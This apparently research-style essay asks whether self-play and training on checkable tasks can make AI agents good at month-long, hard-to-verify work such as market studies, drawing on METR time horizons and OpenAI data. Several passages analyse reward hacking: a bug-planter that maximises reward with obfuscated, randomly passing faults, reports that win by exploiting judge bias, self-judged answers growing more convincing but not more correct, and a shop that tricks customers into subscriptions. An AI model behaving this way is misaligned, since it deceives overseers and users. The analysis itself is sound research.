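Wei and colleagues explain why much longer self-play might stop working here, although it works in Go. In their system, if each repair attempt succeeds with probability p and the solver gets eight attempts, the bug-planter's expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. A clever enough planter could therefore insert a fault that lets the tests pass at random about a quarter of the time, and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it. The planter would earn the maximum and the solver would learn nothing. A less clever one could keep setting a single type of problem, such as ever longer multiplications. Wei and colleagues recommend grounding the tasks in varied real code and stopping before the planter discovers such strategies.

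A milder version of this has already happened. Tests show whether a bug breaks a program, but not whether a programmer would ever write it. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that during plain self-play, a model planted harder but less realistic bugs and got worse at fixing bugs written by people. They then rewarded the model for planting bugs that resembled a set of 900 reference bugs, and mixed the reference bugs into the training. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over plain self-play. The tests gave correct verdicts with and without the reference bugs, but without them, winning at self-play did not quite match what the researchers wanted.

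### Games in words

Board and card games come closest to AlphaZero's conditions. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and the rules determined the winner. To see whether general reasoning improved, *SPIRAL* tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. A Qwen model with four billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model brought it only to 39.7, and training against a fixed opponent mainly taught models to exploit that opponent. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained just 2.0 points, so some of the larger gains may come from skills that ordinary training also teaches.

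A model soon runs out of things to learn from three games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 26 new ones. The code that awards the win was fixed in advance, so the model could not tamper with it. A model from another family then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. A small Qwen model rose from 45.5 to 62.5 on 13 benchmarks by imitating a larger model's play, and then to 64.9 through self-play. Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8. Self-play therefore supplied only 2.4 points of the 19.4-point gain, and imitation worked only slightly better on games than on ordinary problems.

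Games that involve dealing with people raise another problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The optimal reply is to accept any positive offer, but people often refuse unfair ones. Wei and colleagues use this example to argue that an agent that has practised only against copies of itself may do badly with people. They also doubt that extensive self-play would improve a model's ability to communicate in human language. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, models improved little at a strictly competitive negotiation task and tended to overfit.

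### Longer tasks

On longer tasks, an agent may fail every attempt, leaving nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that G attempts all get the same pass-or-fail score is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With four attempts and a 5% success rate, the chance that every attempt fails is 81%. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving partial credit. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, such as payment and to-do apps, completes a task there and then writes a description of what it did. The system saves the state of the apps at the end and at points along the way. The solver starts from the same initial state and gets full marks for reaching the same final state, and part marks for reaching the intermediate ones.

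On AppWorld, a benchmark built from such apps, self-play raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 25.2% to 59.7% without any human-written tasks. Training on human-written tasks instead gave 62.7%, and self-play followed by human-written tasks gave 69.2%. Without partial credit, self-play reached only 45.8%. This is strong evidence that models can generate their own training tasks. People had spent five months preparing AppWorld's data. But by the end of training, the proposer needed only about ten turns to carry out a task, far less than a month of work.

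The method also needs an environment that can be reset and a final state that any good solution would match. Market research has neither, because nobody can reset a market to last January and two good market studies will not match.

In all these systems, something outside the model determines success, whether Python, a test suite, the rules of a game or the saved state of a simulation. Self-play therefore relieves a shortage of tasks, but developers still need a verifier. Where they have one, self-play saves them the slow work of writing tasks by hand.

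### Two competing reports

Suppose a developer has two copies of an agent each write a month-long market study of the same product, and has a model pick the better one. Each copy faces an equally able opponent, and a verdict may cost $20, which is affordable. But an agent wins by persuading the model, while the developer wants a recommendation that will make money. Unlike the rules of Go, which define winning, the judge can only estimate which report deserves to win, so training also rewards agents for matching any systematic error in its estimates.

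Even a slight bias in the judge can let overconfident reports take over. Suppose 90% of the agent's reports are careful and 10% are overconfident, meaning they leave out awkward evidence and sound more certain. The judge picks an overconfident report over a careful one 55% of the time, and picks between two reports of the same kind at random. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its win rate, half of the reports will be overconfident after about 22 rounds, and 90% after about 44.

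The developer would have trouble noticing, because every win is a loss for the other copy and the average win rate stays at 50%. Go programmers have the same problem and solve it by testing new versions against old ones. That test would mislead here, because the judge would prefer the final version's reports to the original's 54% of the time, which would look like modest progress.

Something similar happens with short answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train towards the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through about 65% of the wrong answers.

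Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, it got about 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 8.6 points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest where most attempts fail, as they would on month-long tasks at the limit of an agent's ability. Zhou found that in mathematics, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2%. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and correct answers match exactly.

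The best evidence on the other side is *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which applied self-play to open-ended requests such as creative writing and advice. One model writes difficult requests, a second answers them and a third scores the answers. The scoring model also learns during training, from pairs of answers ranked by two assumptions. The researchers assume that the model trained to answer does better than the one trained to write requests, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks beats one written in one go. Over ten rounds, two small models gained 11.2 and 10.2 points on open-ended benchmarks. When the scoring model was kept fixed, the smaller model's gains levelled off after about three rounds, and it finished 4.4 points lower.

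Judges can therefore improve along with the models they score, at least on short answers and for a while. But this judge began as an existing reward model, so its initial standards came from outside the self-play loop. Other models also grade the open-ended benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the answers became more correct or only more appealing. The assumption that assembled answers were better was not always right, either. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the pairs, it preferred the assembled answers only 21% of the time in the first round, rising later to between 70% and 80%. On a month-long report, assembling separately written parts could easily make the result worse, because the parts have to agree with one another.

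### Markets, competitions and planted mistakes

Real-world outcomes can sometimes replace the model judge. Two agents could forecast a product's first-year sales, with the closer forecast winning. Neither agent could win by persuasion, but the sales figures take a year to arrive and depend partly on luck. If the better agent's forecast is closer 60% of the time, it would need about 65 launches for a 95% chance of winning the majority. The launches could happen at the same time, but a second round of training on new launches would take another year.

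Betting on the forecasts in a prediction market would give earlier scores, because prices move before the sales figures come in. But a price after one week reflects what other traders believe by then, so early profits depend partly on whether those traders find the forecast convincing. Markets also need a question with a definite answer, which "What should this company do next?" rarely has.

Customers can judge some competitions quickly. A company could show two agents' versions of an online shop to different groups of customers and learn within two weeks which sells more. But a version that tricked people into unwanted subscriptions might win. Contests between strategy reports would need expert judges, which brings back the cost and delay of expert review.

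Adversarial review looks more promising, especially in a form borrowed from software repair. One agent would alter a sound report by changing a figure, misquoting a source or making two chapters contradict each other, and another would have to find the change. The change would be on record, so scoring would be free and immediate, and there would be no judge to persuade. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones. Choi and colleagues' bugs did so only after they added reference examples. If experts needed eight hours to find each of 900 real mistakes, a reference set would cost about $1.1 million, compared with $76.8 million for one round of expert review in the earlier example.

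This kind of training should produce better reviewers, and agents that make fewer careless mistakes. It would not teach an agent which market to enter, because nobody can plant a bad recommendation without already knowing which recommendation is good.

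## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to work that is hard to check?

Self-play gives an agent plenty of practice, but only on tasks where something outside the model can score the results. The last reply is that, despite this limit, developers don't need to score a month-long market study, because a model trained on scorable tasks will be good at market studies too. When training on some tasks makes a model better at others, AI researchers call it transfer.

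The reply holds only if skill carries over both from short tasks to long ones and from checkable tasks, such as coding, to work that calls for judgment. A model with only the first kind of transfer might run a year-long software project and still be no help in deciding which of two products a company should launch.

### From short tasks to long ones

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.9, it finishes a five-step task 59% of the time and a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. If a developer trained it on 50-step tasks with 64 attempts at each, all 64 attempts would fail on 72% of the tasks, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks.

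A developer can get around this by linking short problems with known answers, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, and a program can compute that answer from the known ones, so nobody has to write a new answer key. Training begins with short chains and lengthens them as the model improves. If practice on five-step chains raises p, the chance of getting each step right, to 0.99, the model will complete a 50-step chain 61% of the time, which leaves plenty of successes and failures to compare.

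Motwani and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, trained a model this way on chains of school mathematics problems. This raised its accuracy on harder benchmarks, including competition problems, by a factor of up to 2.06. They also proved that, under their assumptions, gradual lengthening needs exponentially fewer attempts than training at full length from the start. As a rough illustration, a model that gets each step right half the time needs about a million attempts for one success on a 20-step chain. If it masters the steps one at a time, it needs about two attempts for a success at each stage, or 40 in all.

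This is good evidence that length alone need not stop training. But in a chain the model is given each next step, while in a month of real work it mostly has to work out the next step itself. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, each repair exposes a problem that nobody could have listed beforehand. A month of work also requires very high reliability. If a 160-hour project were a chain of 160 one-hour steps, the model would need to get each step right 99.6% of the time to finish half of its projects. Agents do better than this calculation suggests when they can notice and repair their mistakes, as they can in software, but an early mistake in a strategy report may never be noticed.

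Developers can also give part of the reward for each intermediate step that a program can confirm, as in the simulated payment and to-do apps described earlier. Self-play in those apps worked much better with this partial credit than without it.

Partial credit can teach the wrong lesson, though. Suppose each of ten steps earns 0.05 and a correct final result earns another 0.5. A cautious agent that always completes the ten steps and then hands in a wrong result earns 0.5. A bolder agent gets everything right in 30% of its attempts and fails after four steps in the others, so it averages

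0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

If an agent carried out a market study, a program could confirm that it interviewed 40 customers, that its sources exist and that its tables add up. Rewarding those steps would make the agent reliable at them. But the program could not confirm that the evidence supports the agent's recommendation, which is what the buyer is paying for.

### From coding to judgment

The case for transfer from coding to work like market analysis is that good programmers and good analysts share many skills. Both have to keep a goal in view for days, notice when a result looks odd and drop an approach that isn't working. But some of what agents learn in coding works only where there is something to test against. Greenblatt attributed agents' long horizons on easily checked software mainly to the way they test and fix their own work, and an agent that has written a market study has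 no tests to run.

If training on checkable tasks improved everything equally, progress should have sped up everywhere once developers began to do a lot of it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models take without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. It also cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to be confident of detecting a change. A program can score WeirdML too, so the difference, if real, suggests that skill carries over unevenly even among checkable tasks.

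### METR's results of November 2026

METR had to rebuild its task suite because the best models were outgrowing it. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even an enlarged suite "nearly saturated" by early 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated, rather than timed, how long people would need for the much longer tasks in the 20 November update, so the horizons at the top of the new scale are probably rougher than those at the bottom.

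Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with four months in METR's original chart.

METR also gave models two kinds of judgment task from AI research. In one, they designed new tests of what AI models can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people. The second result bears on several of the earlier replies as well as this one, because graders have to score arguments. If models still judge short arguments worse than people do, there is little reason to trust their grades on a month-long strategy report that consists of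 many arguments.

Press accounts of the evaluation designs differ. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. But Newsroom America also gives METR's own ratings, which were "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and "clearly below the bar" for models from a year ago. METR's wording is the better guide to what its researchers found. The higher rating may be compatible with staff finding none of the designs useful, since a design can narrowly meet a standard without being useful to researchers. On either account, the best models went from clearly failing to near the threshold within a year.

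### Seven months to a working month

The horizon would need two more doublings to grow from a working week (about 40 hours) to a working month (about 160 hours). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over seven months.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their current length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. If the same held for the new suite, a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours, and a horizon of one working month would be between three and 12 months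 away.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would also affect the growth rate of time horizons. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger contractors, who would have finished sooner than a typical expert. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

Reaching a working month on this suite would not mean that an agent could do an employee's work for a month. METR (2026) calls speculation about the effects of such horizons "fraught". Its tasks at that time were all self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months involves other people. Even the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear. An agent might do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or it might do the whole project alone, and METR had no tasks that could distinguish these cases.

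METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee would often need less time. An AI with a 50% horizon of one month would still have even odds of failing at a month's work.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

Another kind of evidence comes from the work that employees hand to agents, since nobody chose those tasks for being easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

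OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in November, up from 23% in March. These were whatever tasks OpenAI's researchers assigned, whereas the company's earlier report of agents working for days was about well-defined tasks.

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between these figures and METR's own. If β, which sets how steeply success falls with task length, is 1 and a typical task takes three hours, a 46% success rate corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, or one sixteenth of a working week. The March figure corresponds to about 54 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled roughly every five months, more slowly than on METR's suite. But this result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.6, the same two success rates imply a doubling every three months, faster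 than METR's trend. OpenAI's agents are clearly much weaker on delegated work than on METR's tasks, but these two figures can't show whether the gap is growing.

Part of the gap arises because OpenAI and METR measure time differently. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, while METR's contractors start with little or no context. If a newcomer would need three times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as a nine-hour task on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 16 to about five.

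The detailed results also don't closely match how easy the work is to check. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Inference code is fairly easy to test, because a program can time it and compare its outputs. So some of the shortfall at OpenAI probably comes from the difficulty of the engineering, and better graders would not remove that part.

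### Naam's criticism

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data, and similar data from Google, to dispute forecasts that extend METR's trend. It compares estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. Forecasters have estimated this horizon for recent models from their scores on a general index of capability. For 1 September, their method gives 26.7 hours for the best models. Naam's central figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and nine minutes for Google's, so the forecasters' estimate is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

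Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He attributes this to selection, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and real work contains fewer of those. This is close to the bottleneck argument, but his evidence doesn't separate the difficulty of checking from the other ways real work is messy.

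Naam's choice of the 80% horizon may make the gap look larger than it is. Some tasks that employees delegate may be impossible, because the idea doesn't work or the instructions leave something out. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β at 1, that halves the measured horizon. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to a quarter of its true value, and at 20% it falls to zero even for a very good agent. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less detailed data, may be well ahead of both companies.

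The criticism shows that time horizons on self-contained tasks are a bad predictor of what agents can do with ordinary work today. It does not invalidate METR's own measurements, and ordinary work may still follow the same path after a delay.

### One curve or two

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* claims that AI progress on checkable and hard-to-check work follows the same curve, and that judgment is only further behind. If so, developers need only wait for it to catch up. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks hard-to-check work has a separate curve with a lower plateau, which would mean that more training on checkable tasks will at some point stop improving performance on hard-to-check ones.

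A shared curve turns any gap into a delay. If agents' horizon is k times longer on one kind of work than on another, and both double every D months, the second reaches the first's present level after

D × log₂ k

months. With D at 3.6, the factor of 16 from OpenAI's data is a delay of 14 months. The 40- to 60-fold gap that Greenblatt's estimates implied between easily checked software and ordinary work at AI companies is a delay of 19 to 21 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1,000 would mean three years.

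The best support for a shared curve is that METR found similar exponential trends when it measured horizons in other fields, although the horizons differed. But measuring a horizon requires tasks that someone can score, so the fields where Ord expects a plateau are the least likely to appear in such a comparison.

Early data cannot easily decide between the two views. Suppose the success rate on some kind of work follows an S-shaped curve,

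P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − s)/w))

where K is the ceiling, s is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and w sets how gradual the rise is. Long before s, this is very nearly K × e^((t − s)/w). Halving K then has exactly the same effect as delaying the whole curve by 0.69w. A curve that will stop at 50% therefore looks, at first, just like one that is running late on its way to 100%.

The table extends OpenAI's 23% and 46% along two curves, on the assumption that the figures are seven and a half months apart. The curves diverge later, because one has no ceiling and the other has a ceiling of 60%, chosen only for illustration.

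| Months after the 46% figure | No ceiling | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 7.5 | 71% | 57% |
| 15 | 87% | 59% |

OpenAI's figures could favour one view by mid-2027 if the tasks stay comparable. The tasks may well change, because people hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down and look like a ceiling. Rerunning a fixed set of old tasks with each new model would avoid this problem, though impossible tasks in the set could still produce a ceiling. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

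The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that someone understands well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work that falls between tasks and is hard to write down. His own group's tests found that agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he gives this little weight because models may soon overcome it. He worries more that a field will end up optimising the wrong thing, because researchers can see their productivity rise at once while real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, people would still be the bottleneck even if OpenAI's success rates reached 87%.

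### Progress that a pass mark hides

Models might be improving steadily at hard-to-check work without anyone noticing. A researcher who rejects every idea a model proposes will see no progress from year to year, even if the ideas are getting closer to being usable.

A test of 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, shows how this can happen. Each model had three attempts at reproducing an experiment from *AI safety via debate*. In that experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, and one of them is lying. They reveal the image one pixel at a time to a judge that sees only six pixels. The tester listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

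When attempts were graded pass or fail, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, and the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a working search procedure and debate. The versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

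Simple arithmetic produces the same pattern. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q¹⁴:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

The rise from 70% to 80% barely changes the second column, while the last few points change it greatly. METR's ratings of evaluation designs fit this account, since a researcher who asked only whether a design was useful would have missed the improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline".

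The experiment also suggests that a task may look impossible to verify only because models are bad at it. In 2023, every attempt was so far from correct that a checker would have found almost no difference between them. Once models wrote partly working versions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones, and a developer could have used those requirements for training.

This reasoning is weaker for a market study. The tester could list 14 requirements because a published paper had already settled what a correct version was, and the models may have been trained on that paper or later copies of its method. A new research idea comes with no such list. Unlike the failed programs of 2023, most of today's market studies look competent, and it is hard to tell which of several competent studies is right.

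### Separating transfer from other training

Even steady improvement on judgment tasks would not show that skill had carried over from checkable ones, because developers also train on rubrics, expert examples and users' reactions. Any of these could have improved the evaluation designs that METR scored, and outsiders cannot tell how much each kind of training contributed.

A controlled experiment could measure how much skill carries over. A developer would take two copies of one model, train one of them only on tasks that programs can score, and give both the same month-long market studies to write. Experts would then grade the studies without knowing which copy had written them. Dividing the trained copy's gain on market studies by its gain on checkable tasks, each in standard deviations, gives a transfer ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that the gain carries over in full, and 0 that none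 of it does.

Forecasts already include guesses at something like this number. In the baseline of ronbodkin's model, for instance, judgment about real-world value improves a sixth as fast as judgment about which experiments will work at scale.

Measuring the ratio would cost little by the standards of AI training. The developer would need about 350 graded studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. At the earlier price of $1,200 for an eight-hour review, that comes to about $420,000. The experts would still be judging how sound the recommendations looked, because most of the products would not have launched yet.
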